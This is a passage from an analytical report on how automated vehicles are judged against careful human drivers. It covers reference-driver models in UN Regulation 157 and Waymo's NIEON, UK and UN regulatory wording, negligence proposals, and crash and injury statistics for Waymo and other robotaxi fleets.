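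An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how ranking collisions by fault can make a crash worse. Their planner controlled a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching slowly. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave the car more distance to slow down. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse, the planner kept it in its lane, and it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

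## Measuring a car against a careful human driver

A regulator can require an AV to do at least as well as a competent human would have done in its place, instead of ranking every rule in advance. Courts already judge human drivers this way. To check whether a careful human would have stopped in time, someone must first decide when that human notices the danger, how long they take to react and how hard they brake. A *reference driver* is a model of a competent driver that specifies these values.

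### The driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already includes a reference driver. The regulation covers systems that drive a car along a motorway at up to 130 km/h while a human in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. It does not cover robotaxis, but the systems it does cover do all the driving while they are on.

Such a system must not cause a collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex gives guidance on what "preventable" means. The tester simulates a competent and careful driver in the same situation, and if the simulated driver crashes too, the collision counts as unpreventable. The guidance covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

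The annex offers two models of the driver. The simpler one, which I'll call the reacting driver, can only brake. When another vehicle cuts in, he

1. ignores its sideways movement until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since vehicles normally wander that much,
2. takes 0.4 seconds to judge that it is a risk,
3. takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and
4. takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

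The danger must also be close, with less than two seconds to a collision at the current speeds.

Suppose an AV is travelling at 16 m/s (36 mph) past a queue moving at 8 m/s in the next lane. A car pulls out of the queue in front of the AV, moving sideways at 1 m/s and still moving forward at 8 m/s. The case is invented, but the careful human driver's response uses the regulation's numbers.

| Time since the car began to move over | What the reacting driver does | How far the gap has shrunk |
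|---|---|---|
| 0.38 s | Notices the movement | 3.0 m |
| 0.78 s | Judges it to be a risk | 6.2 m |
| 1.53 s | Starts to brake | 12.2 m |
| 2.13 s | Reaches full braking | 16.5 m |
| 2.88 s | Matches the other car's speed | 18.7 m |

If the other car is less than 18.7 metres ahead when it starts to move over, the reacting driver hits it and the collision counts as unpreventable. The closing speed at impact is about 7 mph if the car starts to move over 18 metres ahead, and about 16 mph if it does so 15 metres ahead.

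The other model is an anticipating driver. He checks whether a car moving towards his lane will get there before he has passed it, and whether the gap is shorter than a safe distance. The formula for the safe distance is much like the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 6 m/s². In the example the safe distance is more than 40 metres, so he begins to react as soon as the car begins to move and is braking 0.75 seconds later, about half the reacting driver's delay. He brakes less hard than the reacting driver, but from 18 metres he still avoids the collision with more than two metres to spare.

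Only one of the two careful drivers could therefore prevent the collision, and the annex lets the tester take guidance from either.

The main text also contains a formula for cut-ins. Let *w* be the closing speed in m/s. At the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the line, the AV must be able to avoid it if the time to collision is more than

*w*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

In the example this comes to 1.02 seconds, or 8.1 metres. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.9, the other car takes 1.1 seconds to get that far over, so the formula covers any cut-in that began more than about 16.9 metres ahead. It requires the AV to avoid the 18-metre collision, which the reacting driver could not avoid. But the formula applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A driver who swerves across at 2 m/s reaches the same point in 0.55 seconds,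 so the formula gives no protection in that case.

In the cut-in from 15 metres, an AV that started to brake 0.3 seconds after the other car passed the wandering limit, and then braked like the reacting driver, would use up 11.9 metres of the gap and miss the other car by about three. According to the annex, machines may prevent some collisions that humans can't. The regulation also imposes a general duty to avoid any collision that the system can safely avoid without causing another, which is almost the same as the fifth rule of RSS. The AV's duty therefore isn't limited by human reaction time, but a tester who relied on the reacting driver alone would pass an AV that hit the car.

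The numbers might also be wrong for careful humans. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes that began with a cut-in, both models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one model generally braked later than they did. A model that brakes later than ordinary drivers is a poor benchmark for a "careful and competent" one, at least in cut-ins.

### What the reference driver assumes about everyone else

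All three situations in the annex happen in front of the AV. The duty to detect a risk of collision refers in particular to road users "ahead or beside", so the regulation does not model how a careful driver deals with a pickup about to hit him from behind.

The regulation does cover traffic from behind when the AV changes lanes. The AV must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s², or let the gap fall below the distance the AV travels in one second. If its sensors detect no vehicle, it must assume one is approaching from just beyond their range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

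For example, suppose the limit is 120 km/h and the AV is travelling at 25 m/s. The unseen vehicle is then doing 150 km/h, or 41.7 m/s, and closing at 16.7 m/s. If its driver starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the AV begins to move across, the AV needs

16.7 × 0.4 + 16.7²/(2 × 3) + 25 ≈ 78 metres

of clear lane behind it. An AV whose sensors reach only 60 metres back may not make this change at 25 m/s. Traffic codes don't usually tell a driver how badly to expect other people to break them, but here the regulation does, and an engineer can build to it.

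The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, sets out which aspects of other people's behaviour a safety model has to make assumptions about in common situations. These include how hard a car ahead might brake and how fast a nearby pedestrian might move. A company can follow the standard whether it uses RSS or another model, and an inspector can then check that the company hasn't left out any of the assumptions.

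The standard doesn't fix the numbers. Two companies can both follow it while one assumes that the car ahead will never brake harder than 7 m/s² and the other allows for 10. At 20 m/s, the first company's cars would follow 8.6 metres closer. The standard concerns reasonably foreseeable behaviour, so somebody also has to decide which kinds of rule-breaking qualify. Exceeding the limit by 30 km/h surely does, but it is less clear whether driving the wrong way down a motorway does.

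### NIEON, Waymo's reference driver

Waymo compares its system with a model called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The modeled driver is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Since many real drivers are, NIEON is a harder standard to meet than the average human driver.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests its system against NIEON. Waymo runs both through scenarios in which another road user starts the conflict, and compares how often each collides and how often each has a collision that injures someone. This is one of several tests that Waymo's system has to pass.

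The driver in Regulation 157 always takes the same time to react, but real drivers react faster to some events than to others. When a car directly ahead slams on its brakes, the danger is obvious almost at once. When a car on a side road fails to slow for a stop sign, the evidence builds up gradually. Waymo calls the time this takes the *ramp-up time*, and its researchers fitted a straight line to response times from drivers who had their eyes on the road:

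response time = *a* + *k* × ramp-up time.

The data came from crashes and near-crashes in SHRP2, a large American study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. If *a* were 0.4 seconds and *k* were 0.6 (both invented values), a driver would take 0.7 seconds to respond to a danger that became clear in half a second, and 1.6 seconds if the danger took two seconds to become clear.

NIEON is better suited than RSS to cases where other people break the rules. Under RSS, the AV doesn't have to evade a driver who runs a stop sign until that driver has failed to brake in time. NIEON starts to respond when a watchful person would first be surprised, which may be earlier. However, somebody has to judge when the surprise began, and two people who watch the same recording may disagree by a few tenths of a second.

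The value of *a* also determines how strict the test is. Lowering it makes NIEON respond faster to everything, so the Waymo system has to beat a better driver. The Waymo paper compares this adjustment to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. If *a* falls by 0.2 seconds, a NIEON closing on an obstacle at 20 m/s starts to brake four metres farther from it.

In the best-known comparison, Waymo simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It put NIEON, and then its own system, in place of the driver who had to respond to the conflict. Waymo reported in 2022 that NIEON would have prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while its own system would have prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

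NIEON's own result suggests that an attentive person could have prevented well over half of these deaths without any new technology. The car's lead over NIEON is less certain. It amounts to one crash in eight, and a single city has so few fatal crashes that the lead depends on a handful of simulations. Waymo also built the reference driver, ran the simulations and published the result. The result may still be right, but an outsider would want to repeat the test with a slightly faster-reacting NIEON to see whether the car kept its lead.

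NIEON can't be the whole standard either, because it only covers responses to other people's mistakes. An AV could match it in every test and still start conflicts that no sober driver would. Quick reactions also can do little about a vehicle coming from behind. In earlier simulations from Chandler, published in 2021, Waymo's system as the responding car avoided most crashes and made some others milder. In the rest, a human driver hit it from behind.

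### How the law words the standard

British and UN law state the standard in words but do not specify the reference driver. Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles for judging whether an automated vehicle (AV) can drive itself safely. These principles must aim for AVs to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* explains that they must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without AVs.

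The draft principles set the standard at equivalence, the lower of the two levels that the Act allows. They cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. They also cover two subjects that apply only to machines. An AV must stay within the limits of its authorisation, such as the area it may drive in, and its designers must consider the particular features of the territory where it will operate.

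The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, so the wording is provisional.

British officials want to test AVs' behaviour much as a driving examiner does. The agency that runs the driving test has worked with the vehicle certification agency to turn its examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for AVs. For the lane-keeping systems it assesses, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

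The consultation then argues that if a vehicle shows careful and competent behaviour, AVs collectively will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is doubtful because, although an examiner can see whether a car anticipates hazards on the day, a short test will almost certainly miss a flaw that causes one crash in 100,000 hours. The inference is more reliable for a human learner because we know a good deal about how people drive after passing the test. The Act partly addresses this gap by requiring the government to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year.

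In June 2026, a UN forum approved a regulation on automated driving systems that does cover driverless cars. It sets a similar standard but is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. Countries may also accept it but decline to apply it from the start. A parallel text for countries such as the United States, China and Canada does not bind a country until that country writes it into its own rules, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

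Unlike Regulation 157, the new regulation contains no table of reaction times. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted it explained that the regulation relies more on audits of the manufacturer, a written safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

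GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026 on how to apply the competent-and-careful standard. A manufacturer could use either a reference driver or a list of behaviours to determine what the standard requires, and would have to explain how it did so. A further proposal on GlobalAutoRegs adds that manufacturers may combine approaches and that no approach should be presumed better.

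There is good reason for this flexibility, because nobody has a validated model of how a careful human behaves in every situation a city street can produce. Regulation 157 needed only three situations because it deals with motorways, where there are no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming cars. But two models from that regulation give different results for the 18-metre cut-in described earlier, so two manufacturers who each bring their own model will disagree about far more, and both may say that they meet the standard.

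### What other road users expect

Asking what a careful driver would do isn't much help where careful drivers differ. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, propose to judge driving by what road users expect of one another. They call good driving in this sense *Drivership*, and most of them work at Waymo. They distinguish three kinds of expectation:

- *Empirical* expectations are beliefs about what people will do, drawn from experience.
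- *Normative* expectations are beliefs about what people ought to do, on principles that society agrees on.
- *Furtherance* expectations concern what road users could do to keep improving the transport system.

People may expect a driver to roll slowly through a stop sign, for instance, and still think the driver ought to stop. Keeping an extra gap ahead to allow gentle braking when another car is tailgating might count as a furtherance expectation, since hardly anyone expects it of a human but an AV could do it all the time.

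Fraade-Blanar and colleagues place Drivership among the normative expectations, limited by what is technically and physically possible. So an AV that made rolling stops because everybody does would not be driving well. Drivership also covers what they call socially aware behaviour, where nobody's safety is clearly at stake. For example, a car that blocks a driveway while it waits for a passenger is driving badly, even if it endangers nobody.

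Drivership describes more of good driving than a reaction time can, and it lets the standard rise as expectations do. But it isn't a specification, because two people can hold different normative expectations of the same car. A pedestrian may want it to slow down early for a crossing when the passenger doesn't, and an aggressive driver behind an AV probably believes that it ought to get out of his way. Drivership needs principles that society agrees on, and society often disagrees about the difficult cases.

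There is still little evidence about what the public expects of AVs. The British Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places, which the consultation paper summarises. Participants moderately supported the careful-and-competent benchmark, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was a higher standard than the average driver meets. Many found the phrase ambiguous. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, not crash statistics. One suggestion, which other participants liked, was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark.

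A survey by the consultancy DG Cities, also cited in the consultation, found that safety wasn't a priority for many respondents, but that holding AVs to a higher standard than careful and competent human drivers could significantly increase public support. Both can be true, because people who take safety for granted may not list it as a priority but may still reject an unsafe car. But a handful of workshops and one survey can't show what people would tolerate after a serious crash in their own town.

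### Whether the standard is too low

Some respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence thought that matching a careful human driver was too low a standard, given what AVs can do. The 15-metre cut-in supports their view, because a machine could have reacted faster than a person and avoided a collision.

Anyone can define a higher standard by shortening a reference driver's reaction time, and Waymo's model already has a parameter for this. So it is hard to accept the industry respondents' answer that nobody had defined a higher standard and that it would not be measurable. However, a faster reference driver covers only emergencies, and does not specify how much better than a human an AV should be at choosing its speed past a school.

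Delay is a stronger argument for the lower standard. Suppose AVs that match careful humans would prevent 100 deaths a year, and better ones that take two years longer to develop would prevent 120. With these invented numbers, the stricter rule would not catch up on total lives saved until 12 years after the first cars could have arrived. A government could avoid most of this trade-off by requiring AVs to match a careful human at first and raising the standard later. The UN group will have the chance to do this, because it plans at least two rounds of amendments to its regulation, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

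One respondent feared that a higher standard would make AVs drive so cautiously that people around them became aggressive. That could happen if "higher" meant slower driving and longer gaps, but not if it meant quicker reactions.

A standard for the whole fleet can also hide particular failures. Regulation 157 defines an unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk above that of a competently and carefully driven car. Suppose a fleet avoids ten crashes that careful humans would have had, but causes three that no careful human would have, such as driving into a clearly visible pedestrian. Its overall risk is lower, so on this definition alone the risk is reasonable, though the pedestrians' families would probably disagree.

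### Leaving the judgement to the courts

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose a standard that looks at each crash separately. The law would treat the computer as a driver that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver does. If a human who drove the same way would have been negligent, the computer would be considered negligent too, and the manufacturer would have to pay.

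A negligence claim is much simpler for an injured person than a claim that the product was defective. To prove a defect, she may need experts to examine the software and show that a better design was possible. If the car ran a red light and hit her, she can prove negligence by showing that it did, and a jury can judge this as it would for any driver. The manufacturer can't excuse this by showing that its cars have fewer crashes than humans overall, just as a driver can't excuse running a red light by pointing to a clean record of thirty years.

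The proposal also addresses the objection that companies set their own standard, because a jury has no stake in the result. Under the UN guidance, a manufacturer could choose the reference driver that it then has to match, and the approval authority reviewing that choice would depend heavily on the company's own evidence. Regulators could protect themselves with less effort by requiring a company to publish its reference driver, with every parameter, before it runs the tests. The company could not then slow its reference driver down after seeing a bad result. Waymo has already published a good deal about NIEON.

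Negligence law gives engineers less guidance. Courts judge only after a crash, and they may disagree, so an engineer wouldn't know how hard an AV should brake with a tailgater ten metres behind it. If the AV brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag and the tailgater hits it, a jury would probably ask whether a careful driver would have checked the mirror first. That question is better than any in Regulation 157, whose reference driver ignores traffic behind it, but it doesn't specify a braking rate.

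The negligence standard is also based on what a careful person would do, so on its own it has the same problem with the 15-metre cut-in. No careful person could have stopped, so the computer would not count as negligent. Reasonable care has always changed with the times, so courts could come to expect more of computers as quick reactions became ordinary, but there might be years of crashes before they did.

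## What crash records show

Crash records cover AVs driving among real drivers, including the distracted and aggressive ones whose behavior proofs and reference drivers have to assume. Since the earliest tests, the most common crash has been another driver rear-ending the AV.

### Google's test cars

By late 2015, test cars from Google's self-driving project (later Waymo) had been in 17 minor crashes in 2 million miles, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015). Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan found that self-driving cars crashed about twice as often as ordinary cars but had never been at fault. Usually a human driver had hit them from behind at low speed.

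Google blamed inattentive human drivers for crashes involving its self-driving cars. *A Google self-driving car was rear-ended once again* (Matthews, 2015) retells an example from Chris Urmson, who ran the project. On 1 July 2015, a Google car approached a green light, but traffic had backed up beyond the junction. The Google car and two others stopped to keep the junction clear, and a driver hit the Google car from behind. It is hard to blame this crash on robotic driving, since the other two cars also stopped.

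Schoettle suggested that the cars stopped or slowed where a human might not, and reacted so quickly that they surprised the drivers behind. A crash on 2 November fits his explanation better. A Google car stopped at a red light before turning right, then crept forward to see better. The driver behind had also stopped, but rolled forward and hit the car at 4 mph, perhaps because he thought it was leaving. Edging forward can get an AV through a four-way stop but can also mislead the driver behind.

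Google denied that careful driving caused crashes. But its engineer Dmitri Dolgov compared the cars to "a cautious student driver or a grandma" and said the company was trying to make them more aggressive.

The doubled crash rate was less certain than it sounded. Goodall (2021) explains in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* that it came from 11 crashes in 1.2 million miles of automated driving, or 9.1 per million miles, compared with 4.1 for ordinary cars. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from 4.5 to 16.3, which overlaps slightly with the range for ordinary cars, whose upper end was 4.7.

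The two rates also included different kinds of crashes. California required companies to report every contact, however slight, while human drivers often don't report even substantial damage. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, which Google commissioned, used the SHRP2 recordings of volunteers' driving to include minor human crashes. On that basis, Google's cars had 8.8 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 20.2. Two studies with 11 automated crashes each could therefore suggest that the cars crashed twice as often as people or less than half as often, depending on which human crashes they included.

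### The California collision reports

The pattern continued as more companies began testing. In 13 of the 31 collisions involving self-driving cars in California from the start of 2016, a human driver hit a car in autonomous mode from behind, according to Beene's *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You*. Two of these 13 crashes happened at the same junction in Mountain View, less than a month apart. Both times, a human driver hit a Waymo prototype that had stopped to give way before turning right.

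Goodall reviewed 256 California reports from October 2014 to March 2020 and found that other vehicles hit the AVs from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the human drivers in SHRP2. Both figures include minor contacts, so this comparison is much fairer than the 2015 one.

The gap narrows on similar roads. The human rate in business and industrial areas was 7.6. Waymo, which tested mostly in such areas around Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, and the margins of error overlap. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, tested in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. The human rate for urban streets was 6.6, but it was based on only about five crashes, and probably few of those streets were as busy as downtown San Francisco.

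Goodall then separated crashes in which the AV was moving from those in which it had stopped. Across all companies, the crash rate while moving was close to the human rate on comparable roads, but the rate while stopped was several times higher. He concludes that if the AVs' behaviour contributed, the cause is more likely to be when and where they stopped than how hard they braked.

The two largest companies differ too much for that conclusion to apply to both. The table gives separate crash rates for stopped and moving cars, calculated by multiplying each company's overall rate by the share of its crashes that happened in each condition.

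| Rear impacts per million miles | While stopped | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, downtown San Francisco | 13 | 31 |
| Human drivers, urban streets | 0 | 6.9 |
| Waymo, mostly around Mountain View | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |

Goodall's explanation fits Waymo, but drivers mostly hit Cruise's cars while they were moving, so unexpected braking remains a plausible cause there.

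A car that was stationary when it was hit from behind may have braked too hard. Suppose an AV is travelling at 5 m/s (11 mph) with another car 5 metres behind. The AV brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 0.6 seconds. If the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², he still hits the AV at about 4 mph. The AV would be recorded as stopped, although gentler braking would have prevented the crash.

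### The current record

The best independent figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that is not yet peer-reviewed. It compares 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways.

The data on human drivers' crashes come from state police records. To find comparable AV crashes, the researchers read the reports that companies must send to the federal safety regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 159 of 736 crashes met this test, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

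Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its benchmark uses police records and official mileage data from the cities where it operates. Waymo limits the benchmark to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and adds an estimate of these to the benchmark.

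| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human benchmark | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | Teoh and colleagues |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% | Teoh and colleagues |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% | Teoh and colleagues |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
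| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The newer totals are based on the same method and cover almost five times the distance.

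Without the allowance for unreported human crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Empty cars also complicate the comparison, since 31 of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that injuries were less common in AV crashes than in a national sample of human crashes, and that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the difference. Empty cars can't explain the 68% reduction, because that figure counts crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

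The results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. Their San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city, so the true reduction there may be larger. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that result is based on two crashes.

### Two explanations for the rear impacts

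Goodall found that 73% of AV crashes in autonomous mode were rear impacts. That share could be high because other kinds of crash have become rarer, rather than because something about the cars' driving makes people hit them.

In a two-vehicle rear-end crash between human drivers, one hits and the other is hit, so human drivers are hit in exactly half of their involvements. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, driverless Waymos were hit in 13 of their 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, or 87%. This share is high because Waymos hardly ever hit the vehicle ahead. Per mile, they were hit 40% less often than human drivers. Jang, who included every company that reports to the regulator, found that AVs hit the vehicle ahead in about 12 rear-end crashes for every 100 in which they were hit.

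The crash records make it unlikely that Waymo's current cars get hit from behind much more often than human drivers do, but they are weaker evidence that the cars get hit less. With only 13 crashes, the true difference could be anything from 65% fewer rear impacts to 3% more. The result also depends on which bumps the researchers considered worth reporting. If they had counted nine more, Waymo's rate would have matched the human one. They excluded 209 minor front-to-rear crashes involving AVs from all companies.

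Waymo's own injury figures are less favourable for front-to-rear crashes. At the benchmark rate, its cars would have had 169 such injury crashes over the distance they have driven, but they had 88. That is 48% fewer, the smallest reduction for any type of injury crash Waymo lists. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the benchmark's.

In some of the 88 crashes, the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead. If Waymos did so as rarely as in Teoh and colleagues' sample, they were hit from behind in about 76. If the human total of 169 divides evenly between drivers who hit the vehicle ahead and drivers who were hit from behind, about 85 were hit. By this rough calculation, Waymos were hit only 10% less often than human drivers, or a third more often if the human rate is not adjusted for unreported crashes. People may therefore be running into Waymos about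 as often as they run into one another, at least in crashes that cause injuries.

Even if AVs were hit from behind only as often as the average human driver, their driving style could still be contributing to the crashes. That driver is sometimes distracted and brakes late, and therefore hard, which makes a rear impact more likely. An AV that notices danger early can brake gently, so it should be hit less often than average. If it isn't, abrupt or unexpected stops may be cancelling out the advantage.

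There is some direct evidence of such stops. Teoh and colleagues judged 53 front-to-rear crashes, across all companies, to be serious enough to report. The AV hit the vehicle ahead in three of them, but the researchers thought it was or might have been the main contributor in seven. In at least four of those seven, then, the AV was hit from behind. That suggests the AV's behaviour explains some rear impacts but probably not most of them.

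Jang also looked for signs of abrupt braking by comparing how often AVs and human-driven vehicles were stationary at impact. At junctions and in sideswipes, AVs were stationary far more often than human-driven vehicles in the same position. In rear-end crashes they were stationary less often, in 52% of cases compared with 65%. Jang takes the rear-end figures as a sign that abrupt braking isn't inflating the number of rear impacts. This is weak evidence, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving.

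#### A comparison that would separate them

A better comparison would count rear impacts per mile and per stop for AVs and attentive human drivers on the same streets, at the same times and in similar traffic. If AVs were hit more often per mile but equally often per stop, the extra impacts would come from stopping more often. If they were hit more often per stop, the way they stop would be the more likely cause.

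A company could also run an experiment by randomly giving half its fleet software that brakes earlier and more gently where there is room, and leaving the other half unchanged. Both halves would drive the same streets among the same people, so a difference in rear impacts would have to come from the software.

The experiment would need to count minor bumps. Suppose gentler braking prevents a third of rear impacts, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting this. If it counts only police-reportable crashes, at Waymo's current rate of 0.26 per million miles, it needs about 920 million miles. Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week, so that would take more than four years. If it counts every contact, at the rate of 10.4 per million miles that Goodall found for Waymo's test cars, it needs about 23 million miles, or six weeks.

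### How many miles would be enough

These comparisons work because crashes are fairly common. The mileage argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is mainly about deaths, which are much rarer. Their target is no more than one death per billion hours of driving, or one per 30 billion miles at 30 mph.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are 0.9% of that. At 4 million miles a week, the full distance would take about 144 years. If the fleet instead started at 200 million miles a year and doubled its mileage every year, it would take between seven and eight years. The software would change many times in that period.

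Even 30 billion miles without a death would not be enough, because a car somewhat worse than the target could get through that distance by luck. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *p* deaths per mile, the fleet must drive *n* deathless miles such that

e^(−*pn*) ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ 3/*p*.

For this target, that means about 90 billion miles.

Matching human drivers is also harder to prove than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues supposed. They assumed one fatal accident per 30 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, or roughly one per 80 million. By the same formula, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo has now driven slightly more than that, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim.

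No Waymo was in a fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers in those areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 1.1 over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

The argument is much less damaging for injuries. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts about 1,020, and chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The injury data also weaken the claim that every software change sends the count back to zero. According to an earlier edition of Waymo's figures, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026, so they drove another 50.7 million in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over that distance.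 If a software update made the cars no better than human drivers, the company would notice within weeks.

A low injury rate makes a low death rate likely but doesn't prove it. If the software had a flaw that killed someone once every 500 million miles on average, there would be a 58% chance that it had not yet caused a death in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The fleet could still be much safer than human drivers overall with such a flaw, but it would not be a perfect driver.

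Another limitation, raised by analysts in Quartz (2026), is that the vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Their record therefore can't show how they would do elsewhere.

### Fewer crashes, less fault and avoidable crashes

The evidence of fewer crashes is strong for Waymo. The company and an independent institute used different methods, and both found large reductions on the streets where Waymo's cars operate. These figures count every crash regardless of fault and don't apply to automated vehicles in general.

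Fault is harder to measure. Teoh and colleagues considered the driverless Waymo the main contributor to 5 of its 64 crashes, and possibly to 5 more. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and concluded that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel, which was a mechanical failure rather than a bad driving decision.

Insurance claims are a more direct measure, because claims against a driver usually depend on fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. The study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

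Both measures could make AVs look better than they are. Teoh and colleagues judged fault from the companies' own crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to analyse such descriptions, and it identified the AV as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same text. Insurance claims have a different weakness. The law usually presumes that the driver behind is at fault, so a car that often stopped for no good reason could cause many rear impacts and face few claims.

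Nobody has shown that AVs have no avoidable crashes. As Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, outperforming the average human driver doesn't show this, and it is easier than matching a careful one. A finding that the other driver was at fault doesn't show it either, because the AV may still have had time to avoid the crash. The simulations against NIEON come closer because they model what an attentive driver would have done.

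In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the Waymo was standing still. Some of those cars may have had ten metres of clear road ahead and enough warning to pull forward. To find out, an investigator would need the speed of the approaching vehicle and the space around the Waymo in the seconds before impact. The public reports contain a few coded facts and a short description, which the company has nearly always partly redacted, so outsiders can't tell how many the Waymo could have avoided.

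## Rule-breaking by deployed robotaxis and the official response

Recall reports often contain more information about a car's decisions than crash reports do. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe the defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. In a robotaxi, the defect can be a bad driving decision, and the recall is usually a software update.

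These reports, along with police and press accounts, suggest four ways for an AV to break a rule. Its designers may have left the rule out, or ranked it below a rule it should override. The car may fail to perceive something the rule depends on, such as a row of cones. Or the designers may have chosen to depart from the letter of the law. Each case shows that something can go wrong, but not how often it does, since many cases are known only because a camera or a police officer happened to be there.

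### Departing from the law on purpose

Waymo's cars used to be known for driving timidly. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a passenger whose car sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while somebody unloaded furniture. By 2025 the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said Waymo couldn't have expanded in San Francisco otherwise, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

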